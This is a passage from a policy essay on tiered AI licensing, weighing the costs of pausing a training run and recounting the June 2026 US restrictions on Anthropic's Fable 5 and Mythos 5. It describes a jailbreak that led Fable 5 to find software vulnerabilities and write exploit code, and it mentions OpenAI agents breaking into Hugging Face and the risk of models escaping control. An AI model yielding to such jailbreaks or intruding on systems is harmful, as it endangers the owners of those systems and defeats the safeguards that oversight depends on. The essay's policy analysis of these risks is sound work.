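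A checkpoint test can suddenly move a training run to another tier. Suppose a model in Tier 2 of the hypothetical scheme completes 80% of simulated attacks, the threshold for Tier 3, and the authority needs 45 days to decide whether the run may continue. If the developer has to pause the run during that time, idle chips cost it $864,000 a day.

| Option | Cost to the developer | Danger that remains |
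|---|---|---|
| Pause | $39 million in idle chips, less if it can put them to other work | Somebody could steal the checkpoint |
| Continue under interim conditions | $5 million for extra security (an invented figure), plus $39 million of wasted training if the authority refuses | The model may become more dangerous before the decision |
| Finish but do not release | Lost sales until the decision, and the rest of the run wasted if the authority refuses | The finished model could be stolen, escape control or do harm through internal use |

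If the authority refuses one such run in ten, continuing costs the developer about $9 million on average, which is $30 million less than pausing. Suppose a theft or escape would cost $10 billion. Pausing is then the better choice if it lowers the chance of either over the 45 days by more than 0.3 percentage points. A reduction that large seems quite possible for a model that has just reached the highest tier's threshold, but much less likely for one that has only exceeded a planned compute figure.

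Interim conditions could include Tier 3 security, no internet access, no internal use except for testing, and a new test every two weeks with a score at which training must stop. Without a stopping score, letting training continue could turn into approval by default.

Letting the developer finish training the model without releasing it works if the main danger is misuse by customers, but it does little to prevent theft or loss of control. For example, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face even though no customers were using them.

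### The June 2026 restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

When the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the effect was similar to moving a released product into a higher licensing tier and back, although no licensing tier was involved. Anthropic had released both, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for cyber defence.

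The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June restricted access even for Anthropic's foreign employees, and it led the company to disable both models for everyone. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter gave two legal grounds: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence bodies in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter did not say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, and that it covered all foreign nationals although the rule it cited concerns particular countries. The essay also questions whether letting someone send prompts to a model counts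 as an export.

The actual concern seems to have been a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, objected that the technique was narrow and that nobody can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release a new model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It later reported that all eight of the other models it named, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the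 same exploit demonstration.

The government had a better case than that comparison suggests. Both products use the same underlying model, so only safeguards separated the public version from one that Anthropic considers better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. Even if one jailbreak reveals little, a later one may reveal more. Accounts differ on whether Anthropic had a chance to act before the order. Former White House adviser David Sacks said officials issued it "reluctantly" after the company refused to fix or withdraw the model, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic works with White House after AI security scare*.

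On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned before the version with more, which makes sense if its users are known organisations that defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June the department lifted the restrictions on both models. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments in the department's letter: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity.

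The department kept the power to restrict the models again "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". It is reasonable to make a move down conditional, and the EU does the same when a developer's objection succeeds. But the EU condition is tied to the facts behind the Commission's reasoned decision, so the developer can tell roughly which changes matter. According to Spencer Fane, the American letter contains no criteria for a new restriction and no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

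On 18 June, four members of Congress asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) what criteria the department would use to lift the order and whether it had tested all models by the same standard. The four included Obernolte and Lieu, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Publishing criteria would have forced the department to answer the second question. If Anthropic's comparison was right, a threshold based on the ability described in the Amazon report would have covered the other eight models too. If the department was instead concerned about the stronger ability behind the safeguards, it could have said how well safeguards must work. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, so outsiders had no independent result to confirm or refute it.

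Unpublished criteria also give other developers little to act on. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He added that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary review process, S&P Global (2026) reports. That gives developers a reason to cooperate with officials but doesn't tell them how safe a model has to be. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before release.

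The strongest argument for acting without published criteria is that an authority cannot foresee every emergency and may need to restrict a model within hours, before it has written a rule that fits. This justifies a fast first order better than it justifies 18 days without stated conditions for lifting it, because officials have time to set those conditions once the model is offline.

One starting point is a proposal by Anthropic and several other companies to score jailbreaks on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. Developers should not decide how much each criterion counts, because by Anthropic's account the Amazon technique would score low on added ability. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could publish a general control with technical parameters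 for all developers.

A licensing authority could have the power to issue emergency orders that lapse after 14 days unless it publishes the ability it is worried about, the test it will use and the result that would end the restriction. It would leave out any details an attacker could use. In this case the deadline would have fallen on 26 June, the day the department first eased the order.
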